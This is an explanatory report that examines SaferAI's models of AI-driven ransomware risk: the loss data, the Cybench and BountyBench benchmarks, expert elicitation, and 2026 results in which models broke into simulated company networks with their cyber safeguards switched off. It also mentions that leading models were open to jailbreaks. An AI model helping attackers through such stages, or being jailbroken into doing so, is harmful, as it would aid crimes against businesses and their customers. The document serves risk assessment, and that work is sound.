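Security companies are the main source of these inputs, and their figures differ severalfold. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) found average ransom payments ranging from about $550,000, from the incident response firm Coveware, to $2.73 million, from the security company CrowdStrike. The gap may partly reflect which victims each company surveyed or helped, but the paper also warns that vendors have a commercial reason to publish large numbers. Victims often report a loss before they recover some of the money, and incident databases mostly contain expensive cases. Police data understates losses because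 most victims never report the crime. The head of the FBI's complaint centre said that its complaints represented only 10–12% of US cybercrime victims in 2016.

Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys of randomly chosen firms, which avoid much of this bias. The survey they use for business losses covers 2,180 British firms and breaches of every kind, so it isn't much help in estimating the damage from one type of ransomware attack on one size of firm.

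Average ransom payments are also very unstable. Coveware's average was about $377,000 in the third quarter of 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*) and $1,880,612 three quarters later (Coveware, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, 2026). The median hardly changed, rising from $140,000 to $150,000. The average rose fivefold mainly because of a few very large payments, many of them from law firms after one group threatened to publish stolen records.

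Inferring a mean from a median is unreliable when the ratio between them changes from year to year. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives both for ransom demands across firms of all sizes. The mean was 2.2 times the median in the 2024 survey, 2.7 times in 2025 and 4.5 times in 2026. If Murray and colleagues had used 2.7 instead of the ratio of five from the year before, their expected ransom would have been about $86,000 rather than $165,000.

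The share of victims who pay is uncertain too. Coveware's figure had fallen to 23% by late 2025, while 49% of the organisations with encrypted data in Sophos's 2025 survey had paid. Coveware's overall rate may be too low for this scenario. *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (Coveware, 2025) reports that Akira, a group that attacks mid-sized firms in large numbers, makes lower demands but gets paid more often than average.

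Recovery costs matter more, and the estimate for them comes from a single survey question. Sophos asked each organisation about its most significant attack, so the average is too high for organisations that had more than one. The average also includes attacks that the victim stopped in time, which make up 45% of the cases among organisations with 100–250 employees, so it is too low for an attack that succeeds. If the stopped attacks had cost nothing, the others would have averaged $1.16 million, and the model's total would be about $170 million. Only 9% of the attacks on organisations of this size ended with data both encrypted and stolen, which is the only outcome the model counts as a success.

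There is almost no data on failed attacks, because gangs don't publish their failures and many targets never notice them. A gang with 13 successes a year might have made 200 attempts with a 6.4% success rate or 64 attempts with a 20% success rate. The damage is the same in both cases, but if the number of attempts stayed the same, a perfect AI assistant could raise the number of successes almost sixteenfold in the first case and only fivefold in the second.

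Even good figures go out of date quickly. In Sophos's 2025 survey, 32% of attacks across all firm sizes began with a software flaw, but a year later the share was 18%. If the share for smaller firms fell in proportion, the baseline would have five or six gangs instead of ten, and the total would drop to about $59 million. The median ransom payment also fell, to $50,000 for firms with revenue under $50 million, a slightly broader group than the one in the model.

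### Why the baseline leaves out AI

Murray and colleagues use damage in a world without useful AI as their baseline, rather than current damage, because they wanted to measure everything AI adds, including what it has already added. Attackers in this baseline may have an AI system, but it can't solve even the easiest of the test tasks that the researchers later use to measure AI ability.

They argue that their data roughly describes such a world, since most of it covers the two or three years before AI use became widespread among attackers. They point out that in May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. That is still five exercises, so GPT-4o was probably already too capable for the strict definition. Some of the inputs also cover a later period. The recovery cost, for instance, comes from an early 2025 survey that asked about the previous 12 months.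 But AI seems unlikely to have changed ransomware very much by then.

Updating the baseline is now harder because newer data includes attacks in which criminals used AI. Suppose that a type of attack would cost $100 million a year without AI, that today's AI has raised this to $130 million, and that an analyst mistakes the higher figure for the baseline. If experts say that a stronger AI would double the damage compared with no AI, the analyst will estimate the total at $260 million instead of $200 million. If the experts give the $200 million total directly, the analyst will subtract too much and attribute $70 million of added damage to AI instead of $100 million.

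Defenders use AI as well. Sophos's 2026 report suggests that attacks through software flaws fell partly because AI helped find the flaws and firms kept up with patching. If so, AI pushes the newer damage figures both up and down, and nobody can simply subtract its effect. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that damage data is too incomplete to show gradual AI-driven increases directly. The older data is mostly free of AI's effects, but it describes current gangs and their victims less well each year.

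## Using benchmark scores as evidence of attacker capability

To estimate what AI adds to the baseline, a modeller first needs to know how capable the AI system is. SaferAI measures this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. It uses the hardest task the system can solve as its risk indicator, and experts estimate each risk factor for attackers whose AI can solve that task.

The experts only have to make their estimates once. When a company releases a new model, anyone can look up its score, find the matching task and use the existing estimates. SaferAI can also ask the experts about tasks that no AI has solved yet, to get estimates for future systems. Both uses depend on the score being a good guide to how much the AI would help a criminal.

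### Choosing two benchmarks

Murray and colleagues had five requirements for a benchmark:

- The best AI systems still fail many of the tasks. Otherwise the scale has no room for more capable ones.
- Security researchers know the benchmark and trust it.
- The tasks resemble what attackers do, in a setting that is as realistic as possible.
- The scoring is fixed. If another AI grades the answers, or if the score is a ranking against other models, the same score can mean something different a year later.
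- The tasks have an order of difficulty, so that the hardest one solved can stand for overall ability.

The researchers looked at about two dozen benchmarks and used only two in their models. They often rejected a benchmark because it consisted of multiple-choice questions or used an AI as the grader.

Cybench's 40 tasks come from capture-the-flag contests, in which players attack a deliberately flawed program or crack a code to find hidden text. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code) and exploiting software flaws.

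BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies paid rewards to outside researchers. It tests whether an AI can find, exploit or repair each one. SaferAI uses the scores for finding flaws, which it considers the hardest of the three and the most relevant to its scenarios. SaferAI describes BountyBench as having 40 flaws, but its list of the benchmark's tasks has 47 entries.

### Putting the tasks in order

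Cybench measures a task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. These times range up to nearly 25 hours, according to the website AI World. The measure is noisy, since some tasks take long only because they are tedious, and the fastest team may be far from typical.

BountyBench has no comparable measure of task difficulty. The size of the reward didn't track difficulty well, so the researchers had a language model order the tasks in four ways. It scored each task's difficulty, estimated how long a human would need, repeatedly removed the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly removed the hardest.

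They merged the four lists with a Borda count, a method from voting theory that in its simplest form adds up each item's positions. A task that comes 10th, 12th, 8th and 14th has a total of 44, so it ranks as easier than a task with a total of 50. A cybersecurity expert also ranked some of the tasks as a check.

Merging the lists evens out errors that differ between them. But a language model produced all four, so if it overrates the difficulty of a certain kind of flaw, it will probably do so in every list.

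### Turning a score into a position

An AI system can fail easier tasks and still solve harder ones, so the researchers need a rule for deciding how far up the scale it has reached. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, running o3. It found five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the merged list.

The rule adds up these ranks, which gives S = 113. It then places the system at the largest k for which

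**1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 ≤ S**

The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would make 120. So SaferAI places the system at task 14, as if it had solved only the 14 easiest tasks.

The system had actually solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones that it supposedly couldn't do. Other rules would have been about as reasonable. Counting the solved tasks would put the system at 5, and taking the hardest one it solved would put it at 41.

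The table applies SaferAI's rule to this system and to three invented ones.

| Tasks solved | Sum of ranks | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 | 113 | 14 |
| Only the nine easiest | 45 | 9 |
| Only the hardest | 47 | 9 |
| All except the easiest | 1,127 | 46 |

A system that can find only the hardest flaw gets the same position as one that can find only the nine easiest, although a skilled gang would probably much prefer the first. A system also cannot reach the top if it fails only the easiest task.

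The scale is also coarser than the full list of tasks. Collecting estimates for all 47 tasks would take too long, so SaferAI chose ten from each benchmark for its simulated experts (language models playing specialists) and five of those ten for the human experts. SaferAI then rounds a system's position down to the nearest chosen task. On BountyBench, the ten include task 16 but nothing between 16 and 31, so a system at position 30 gets the same estimates as one at 16.

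This seems to have caused a mistake in the human experts' version. Murray and colleagues place the 2025 state-of-the-art system at the librechat task, which they say has rank 13, but their table of chosen tasks gives it rank 16. If the table is right, the task is above the system's position, and the rule should have moved the system down to the next chosen task, which has rank 3. The model would then overstate what AI could do in 2025.

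For Cybench, the researchers lacked results for individual tasks, so they started from an overall score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 tasks it attempted, or about 20. Cybench's published code contains 42 tasks, two more than its paper lists. The researchers counted the five untested tasks as failures and assumed that the model could do the 20 easiest of the 42. Of those 20, the hardest task chosen for the simulated experts was number 19, and the hardest chosen for the human experts was number 11.

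The researchers tried two other ways of reading the score, based on Anthropic's results for easy, medium and hard tasks, and described all three readings as almost perfectly consistent. But for the human experts' version, they had chosen no task between positions 11 and 24, so any position in that range would have given the same answer.

The 2025 state-of-the-art setting therefore combines the Cybench ability of one company's model with the BountyBench ability of another's. The BountyBench figure was probably too low even then, because the benchmark's public leaderboard didn't include newer models. On the other hand, the agent had three tries at each task, while the estimates assume that an AI succeeds on its first try.

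### Matching benchmarks to risk factors

Each risk factor in a model depends on one of the two benchmarks. These are the choices for the small-firm ransomware scenario:

| Risk factor | Benchmark | SaferAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | BountyBench | Tasks involve exploiting internet-facing software |
| Execution | BountyBench | Tasks use a realistic hacking environment |
| Privilege escalation | BountyBench | Some tasks target it directly |
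| Lateral movement | Cybench | No ideal match, but a few tasks involve several servers |
| Impact | Cybench | Cryptography tasks bear on encrypting the victim's files |
| Whether the victim pays | Cybench | No ideal match, but better encryption may strengthen the gang's position |
| Number of actors | BountyBench | Easier early stages should attract more attackers |
| Attempts per actor | BountyBench | Easier early stages should allow more attempts |
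| Recovery cost | Cybench | Encryption affects the cost of getting data back |
| Size of the ransom | Cybench | Probably only weakly related to either benchmark |

The model's other four stages have no benchmark because their baseline success rates are already high.

The first three matches are reasonable, but the last few are hard to defend. Cryptography puzzles mostly involve breaking badly designed codes, while a ransomware gang needs to apply a good one, which gangs could do long before they had AI. An AI's skill at these puzzles is also very weak evidence that it can persuade a frightened company director to pay. The researchers concede that the size of the ransom may not belong in the uplift part of the model.

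Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people. This is a serious gap for the OC1 phishing scenario, where the whole attack depends on a convincing email. SaferAI assumes that an AI's hacking ability gives some indication of its other abilities. This was fair when most of an AI's skills came from the same general training and improved together, but some of SaferAI's experts thought that newer training methods had weakened the link between technical and negotiating skill.

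Using several benchmarks for each factor would require many more expert estimates. With five tasks on each of two benchmarks, an expert would have to consider 25 combinations per factor instead of five levels, or 250 estimates instead of 50 for ten factors. The researchers suggest that, in later models, experts could estimate only the combinations that matter most.

### Do hacking tests measure risk?

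Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) doubt that better benchmarks would solve the problem. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, they argue that testing what an AI can do leaves out whether attackers would adopt it and how much damage they could do with it. When they examined language models as assistants for cyberattacks, the models complied with most requests but gave only moderately accurate help. They judged the risk from this use to be moderate because it gave attackers little operational advantage and had limited potential for damage. They called for more realistic models of how attackers behave and for evaluations that include economic measures.

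SaferAI largely agrees. Its report, which Adam Swanda co-wrote, cites the paper to support its case against capability thresholds. A model with four risk factors directly addresses the complaint about damage.

The approach deals less well with adoption, because the models assume that every attacker in the scenario has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and uses them. An expert can still predict that few new gangs would form, but the only evidence about the AI behind that prediction is a BountyBench score. The result is best read as the damage expected if attackers fully adopted AI.

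The tests may also reward skills that most criminals don't need. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, points out that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag tasks, because criminals want easy money rather than a challenge. He hadn't seen attackers regularly use AI to find new flaws, and he thought this was because flaws several years old still worked well enough for them. If he is right, progress on the hardest tasks might hardly change the damage done by an ordinary ransomware gang, but it could matter much more when a state agency attacks a well-defended target.

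But Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack for them. An attacker with no interest in difficult hacking would still benefit from an AI that does the work cheaply. A benchmark that records only whether the AI solved a task doesn't measure that benefit.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Cybench stopped being a useful scale within four months of SaferAI's report. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report Anthropic published with the model), lists first-try scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. AI World says that Opus 4.6 needed up to 30 tries per task to reach 100%, but agrees that Mythos Preview solved every task on its first try. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview result in April 2026 and no longer considers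 Cybench informative about its best models.

Other tests, including ExploitBench, are also becoming saturated. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

The strongest recent evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that the UK government's AI Security Institute built to imitate a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. Its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

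Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that a UK institute spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test network with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, whose release OpenAI had delayed because of its cyber abilities, did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

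The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would behave differently. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These advantages are significant, but the models still planned and completed a whole attack on a hardened network without human help, which is far more than SaferAI assumed in its 2025 state-of-the-art setting.

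### Has the saturated setting arrived?

SaferAI's saturated setting describes an AI that reliably solves every benchmark task used in the models. This was hypothetical in 2025, but existing systems now meet the Cybench part of that description.

SaferAI's own conversion rule would not quite show this. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on only 35 tasks, and it solved them all. If the untested tasks count as failures, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's position is 35, just short of the top chosen task at 38. This is a flaw in the rule, since there is little reason to think that a model that solved every task it was given would fail all the others.

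The BountyBench half is less certain, because the 12.5% score from 2025 is almost no guide to current systems. Indirect evidence suggests that today's best models would do very well. BountyBench tests whether an AI can find flaws in real software, and AI World reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in systems that people use, including one that was 27 years old. A high BountyBench score could still overstate a newer model's ability, because the flaws are public and the model may have seen some of the answers in training.

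The saturated setting is therefore probably a better description of today's best AI than the 2025 state-of-the-art setting, though it may still understate that AI's capability. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have perfect Cybench scores in the system card notes, yet Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. A benchmark can't distinguish between systems that both reach its maximum score, and SaferAI's experts gave no estimates for capability beyond that level.

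The damage SaferAI estimated for the setting isn't necessarily occurring now, because the estimate assumes unrestricted access and companies put safeguards on their most capable models. Murray and colleagues say that a later version could include the probability that an attacker gets full access as a multiplier. They left it out because even leading models were vulnerable to jailbreaks in 2025. It would matter more now, when the best models may be able to do much more than a typical criminal can get from them.

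### What could replace a saturated benchmark

The simplest replacement is a harder benchmark, but it may not stay useful much longer than Cybench did. The AI Security Institute also tracks time horizons, the length of task that an AI can complete with 80% reliability. This resembles Cybench's ranking by human solve time, but the scale can be extended by writing longer tasks. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling roughly every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, according to the news site The Decoder. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though the estimates for those two models are very uncertain.

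Simulated networks would suit SaferAI's models better in some ways. The institute notes, in a passage quoted in *How good is Mythos?*, that even the hardest capture-the-flag tasks test single skills. A real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines, and a simulated network can show where in that chain an AI fails. It also covers lateral movement, for which SaferAI had no good benchmark, and measures time and cost, which directly affect how many attacks a gang could attempt.

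However, a range is only one network, so it has the same weakness as the attack trees that SaferAI rejected. Twelve successes in 12 runs also do not establish a 100% success rate, even on Zero Energy, because a system that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Adding human defenders would make the test more realistic but also slower and harder to repeat in the same way for each new model.

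Controlled uplift studies come closest to providing the inputs that risk models require. They compare a group of people using an AI system with another group doing the same task without it. Meta ran one for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of tests for its Llama 3 models. Murray and colleagues say they would ideally use such studies, but that the studies are expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, researchers could not recruit a leading state's top hacking unit to attack a weapons contractor with and without AI. Uplift studies also measure only existing systems, while a benchmark lets experts consider an AI that can solve tasks no current system can.

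In the ransomware baseline, 6.4% of attempts succeed. To detect a doubling of that rate with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, researchers would need about 330 attempts in each group. At SaferAI's estimate of five working days per attempt, that comes to about 13 years of work. Studying one stage at a time is more practical. Detecting a rise in the success rate at initial access from 60% to 80% would take about 80 attempts per group, and each attempt would be much shorter.

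SaferAI would have to collect the estimates again whichever indicator it chooses, because the existing ones refer to particular Cybench and BountyBench tasks. The plan was for experts to make the estimates once and for others to reuse them as AI improved, but for Cybench this arrangement lasted about four months.

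## Asking experts how much AI helps attackers

No dataset links a benchmark position such as "task 14" to how much an AI at that level would help a ransomware gang, so SaferAI asks cybersecurity experts to estimate it. It has done this twice, in a small pilot in March 2025 and in a longer study for its December 2025 report.

### The IDEA protocol

Both studies follow the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a version of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s to collect expert judgements over several rounds. Researchers in Australia created IDEA after their government asked for help with biosecurity decisions, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, explain how to run it. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe SaferAI's version:

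1. **Investigate.** Each expert receives the risk model, the baseline figures and the benchmark tasks, then makes estimates alone and writes down the reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers collect the answers and bring the experts together to talk through the biggest disagreements.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second-round answers mathematically.

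The experts don't have to reach a consensus. The discussion is there to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning.

For each estimate, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies in the range. An expert estimating how many gangs would use a certain AI to attack small firms might give a low of 8, a high of 40, a best guess of 15 and a confidence of 80%. If the expert is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the ranges given with 80% confidence will contain the true value.

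Experts give the extremes first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Their confidence in the range can't go below 50% because that would mean they think the truth is probably outside it, and people rarely believe that about a range they have just chosen.

Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question when asking for the probability of a single event, since few people can say how confident they are in a probability. SaferAI still asks it for attack stages. This seems fine, because the "probability" of getting into a network is a success rate over many attempts, and an expert can be more or less sure of a rate.

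For each benchmark task, SaferAI asks the experts to imagine an AI that solves it more than 90% of the time but usually fails at anything harder. It also encourages them to consider what else such an AI could probably do.

### The March 2025 pilot

The pilot covered one step of one attack scenario. A criminal group has used targeted phishing emails to get into a company in the S&P 500 (an index of large US firms) and must now develop and deploy malware there. In an earlier study, professional forecasters put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI. Murray and colleagues asked how that chance would change if the group used AI systems that could solve five increasingly hard Cybench tasks.

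The researchers invited 20 experts from universities, think tanks, research labs and government. Eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after the first hour. The researchers also excluded two who had misread the question, which left seven people for the first two tasks and five for the other three. The workshop lasted two hours, and the experts worked in two separate groups. Each task took 15 minutes, with seven and a half for reading and a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for the final answer.

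These are all the final answers, with the time that the fastest human team took on each task:

| Hardest task the AI solves | Human time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
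| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30–35% chance of success with the AI of early 2025 and 40–65% with an AI that saturates Cybench. The second range doesn't show that the experts split into two groups on the hardest task. None gave an estimate between 38% and 70%, so the average of 58% is not close to any expert's answer.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought contest tasks were too self-contained, since real malware development involves many connected problems. They also thought few people know how to get good work out of an AI.

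The two groups never discussed the tasks with each other. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a study that reruns expert panels with language models, calculates that the groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average over the five tasks. On the fourth task, the gap between their averages grew from 18 points before the discussions to 25 afterwards. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a task was to whether it resembled a real network. The five answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five, and one persuasive person in each group could have produced the split.

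Discussion also did some good. One expert first answered 75% for the easiest task, an AI that can do seven minutes of human work, and lowered this to 30% after talking to the others. The expert recorded no reason, but an initial misunderstanding seems likely.

Some participants felt pushed to raise their answer each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. This can't explain every answer, since the three members of Group A who stayed to the end gave a slightly lower average for Unbreakable than for Network Tools. One of them explained that Unbreakable was more tedious than creative. Giving each expert the tasks in a different order would still be an easy improvement.

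Two later AI systems, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview, reached perfect Cybench scores, but only Mythos Preview completed a simulated company network, the first AI to do so. This supports Group B's view that contest scores are a poor guide to messier work. Later results don't support the group's low estimates for AI in general, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the hardened Zero Energy network. Criminals' skill at using AI also matters less when the AI can plan and carry out the whole attack.

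### The nine-expert study

For the December 2025 report, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked only on the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used language models as simulated experts.

Murray and colleagues asked experts about the ten risk factors they had matched to a benchmark, five of which are attack stages. In each round, experts estimated every factor at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, so an expert who completed both rounds supplied 400 numbers, along with written reasons.

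Hemming and colleagues recommend asking experts no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. SaferAI let its experts answer in their own time, which could take up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. Between the rounds, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) questioned the experts' reasoning in online meetings.

The experts agreed more closely after the meeting. Lorenz and Fritz's measure of the differences within the panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between the rounds. But the experts didn't mention the group average in their written reasons, so it is hard to tell whether better arguments persuaded them or they just didn't want to stand out.

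#### Why quantities varied more than probabilities

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, than about the success rates of attack stages. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about success rates stayed about the same.

Murray and colleagues point out that this could simply be because a probability can't exceed 100%. In the baseline, 60% of attempts get past initial access, so even a perfect AI could multiply that rate by at most 1.67. The number of gangs has no such limit, so one expert can estimate that ten gangs will become 12 while another estimates 200.

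The limit also matters for total damage. If AI raised all five of the estimated stages to 100%, the overall success rate would rise from 6.4% to about 58%, roughly nine times as high. So if one expert thinks AI is useless for breaking into firms and another thinks it makes those five stages certain to succeed, their estimates of the success rate differ by a factor of about nine at most. Two experts could easily differ by more than that on the number of gangs alone, so anyone trying to narrow the estimate of total damage would do better to start with the quantities.

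The benchmarks may also contribute to the spread. Estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. BountyBench may be more relevant to its risk factors, or the five tasks SaferAI chose from it may cover a wider range of difficulty.

#### Did the experts know when they were outliers?

Experts might be expected to give wider ranges when their best guesses are far from those of the other eight. To test this, Murray and colleagues calculated, for each expert, the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. A correlation of 1 means that the expert's ranges always get wider as the best guesses get further from the average, and 0 means there is no relationship.

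The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. At least one expert was therefore about as confident in unusual answers as in ordinary ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that some experts may be systematically overconfident or underconfident.

That is possible, but the score is rough. It uses the width of an expert's range but not their confidence in it, so a range of 10 to 30 counts the same whether the expert is 60% or 95% sure of it. It also measures distance from the group rather than from the truth, so it would give a low score to an expert who is confident in an unusual estimate because they know something the others don't.

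### Disagreements about crime

Many of the experts' arguments were about how ransomware gangs work, not about AI. Even if they had agreed on exactly what an AI can do, they could still have given very different estimates.

Experts disagreed most clearly about the number of gangs. Some said that the main obstacle to becoming a ransomware affiliate is getting accepted, not technical skill. LockBit, for example, asked its affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without an operator and use freely available old ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. The first group replied that a gang's threats are credible only if victims recognise its name and people visit its website.

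Unlike a harder benchmark, records that police seize from ransomware operators might resolve this, if they show how many applicants the operators turned away and why. Analysts could also track the share of attacks that come from gangs without a known operator. If AI improves for several years and that share hardly changes, reputation is probably the real barrier.

Some experts raised the number of gangs for a different reason. The baseline has about 200 gangs of the right size, but only ten carry out this kind of attack. AI could lead some of the others to switch to it. That would increase the damage in this scenario, but those gangs would make fewer attacks elsewhere, which would offset part of the increase. An expert who counts only new criminals and an expert who also counts switchers are estimating different quantities. SaferAI could ask for estimates of new criminals and switchers separately.

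The experts disagreed about whether criminals would want to attempt more attacks with AI's help. Finding flaws and writing code to exploit them takes up much of a gang's time, and several experts thought AI could cut that time drastically. Others doubted that gangs would use the time saved for more attacks, since more attacks attract more attention from the police. The experts found this hard to include in their estimates.

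According to the methodology paper, one of SaferAI's ransomware models implies that each gang will make substantially more attacks once AI saturates BountyBench, enough for companies that track criminals to notice. If the number of attacks per gang stays flat when gangs have access to such an AI, the sceptics were probably right. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI keeps improving and attack numbers also change for other reasons.

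The probability that a victim would pay was one of the most disputed. Some experts said that payment depends on company policy, and that police negotiators would outclass any AI. Others thought an AI could pick out the most damaging files and help gangs with poor English write more persuasively. Experts also disagreed about the size of the ransom. Some said that gangs already ask for what they think a firm can afford, and that a much larger demand might put it out of business. Others thought an AI might help gangs find crueller threats, such as harming a hospital's patients. Transcripts of real negotiations could show how often the gang's wording or choice of files changes the outcome.

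### Disagreements about AI

The experts disagreed about AI mostly over how much it helps hackers who are already skilled. For the stage in which the gang runs its malicious software, some expected AI to improve the weaker gangs and so raise the average. Others replied that any gang at this level already has the necessary skills. They added that improving the weaker gangs might not change much, because a few groups probably carry out most of the attacks. As evidence, they noted that the top eight access brokers account for 80% of the access for sale.

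This argument depends on which average an expert has in mind. Suppose that eight weak gangs make 50 attempts a year each and succeed 2% of the time, while two strong gangs make 800 each and succeed 7.5% of the time. Together they match the baseline of 2,000 attempts and 128 successes. An AI then raises the weak gangs' success rate to 8% and leaves the strong gangs' rate unchanged. The success rate averaged across gangs rises to two and a half times its previous level, from 3.1% to 7.9%, but the rate averaged across attempts rises by only 19%, from 6.4% to 7.6%.

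The model multiplies the success rate by the number of attempts, so the rate must be an average over attempts. An expert who pictures a typical gang instead will overestimate the damage in a case like this. Stating this definition of the rate in the question would remove some of the disagreement without new research.

The experts also disagreed about how much AI helps once the gang is inside the network. Some argued that gaining administrator rights depends mainly on how the victim has set up its systems, so AI would add little unless it could find entirely new flaws. Others thought most small firms' systems are so badly configured that AI could help a gang find its way around and take control. AI might also help the gang finish before anyone noticed, though automated defences react quickly enough to reduce this advantage.

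Sceptics doubted that AI would soon do better than skilled humans at lateral movement. Their opponents pointed to the harder Cybench tasks, which take people hours of trial and error. But trial and error inside a company's network can set off alarms.

The Zero Energy test does much to settle the argument about skill. It doesn't settle the one about alarms, because nobody was defending the network. Researchers could test that by running the same attacks, with and without AI, against a working security team. Murray and colleagues also want to predict the results of controlled uplift studies and register their predictions in advance. This would show whose estimates were better, at least for the stages such a study can cover.

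Experts disagreed partly because of the choice of tasks. When discussing initial access, they noted that a BountyBench task involving a flaw in the web server software Gunicorn resembled a real break-in more closely than the task ranked above it. An AI that solves the Gunicorn task might therefore help a gang more than the ranking suggests. SaferAI instructs experts to assume that an AI can do every task ranked below the hardest one it solves, so their estimates should never fall as the tasks get harder. But experts could still judge each step up either by its difficulty or by its relevance to the attack.

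### Mistakes and misread questions

A few answers look like errors. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which would mean that AI makes attackers much less effective. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert overlooked the baseline.

Ambiguous wording in the question about ransoms may be another explanation. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity when they put the question to language models. The information sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. Most of the models started from the product of the two, $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid by those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Most of the human experts seem to have read the question correctly, but any who made the models' mistake would have started from a figure 3.3 times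 too low.

Another expert gave the same answer for all five tasks on one factor. This could be carelessness or a considered view. For example, someone who believes that only reputation keeps new gangs out should give the same number of gangs for every AI.

Disagreements caused by errors like these are the easiest to resolve. A spreadsheet can flag any answer that is below the baseline or doesn't change between tasks, and the organisers can ask the expert about it. In the pilot, talking to participants afterwards was enough to confirm that two of them had misunderstood the question.

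### Small samples, anchoring and averaging

Nine people is a small panel. The pilot paper quotes Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), who say that Delphi studies rarely have fewer than ten participants but that there is no agreement on the right size. By comparison, a 1990 risk assessment of five US nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years, according to Lorenz and Fritz.

The way SaferAI found its experts may matter more than their number. It used a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could reach and who agreed to help. The 34 who didn't take part may have had different views, perhaps because people who worry about AI are more willing to spend a month on a study of its risks. The mix of people also has a large effect in a small panel. If one member of Group A in the pilot had shared Group B's view, the average for the hardest task would have been about seven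 points lower.

In research on expert elicitation, Hemming and colleagues report that organisers can't tell in advance which specialists will be reliable, and that a varied group with a structured discussion does better than a few well-known experts. A record on similar questions does identify good estimators. SaferAI gave its nine experts simple calibration exercises but weights their answers equally. It could add questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the share of victims who pay a ransom next quarter, and give more weight to the experts who answer them well.

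Averaging experts' estimates also helps. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that the pooled judgement of a group "almost always outperformed individuals", and that discussion improved the estimates further. Their experts estimated quantities in natural resource management, and the researchers could look up the true values, which nobody can yet do for the effect of a future AI on ransomware.

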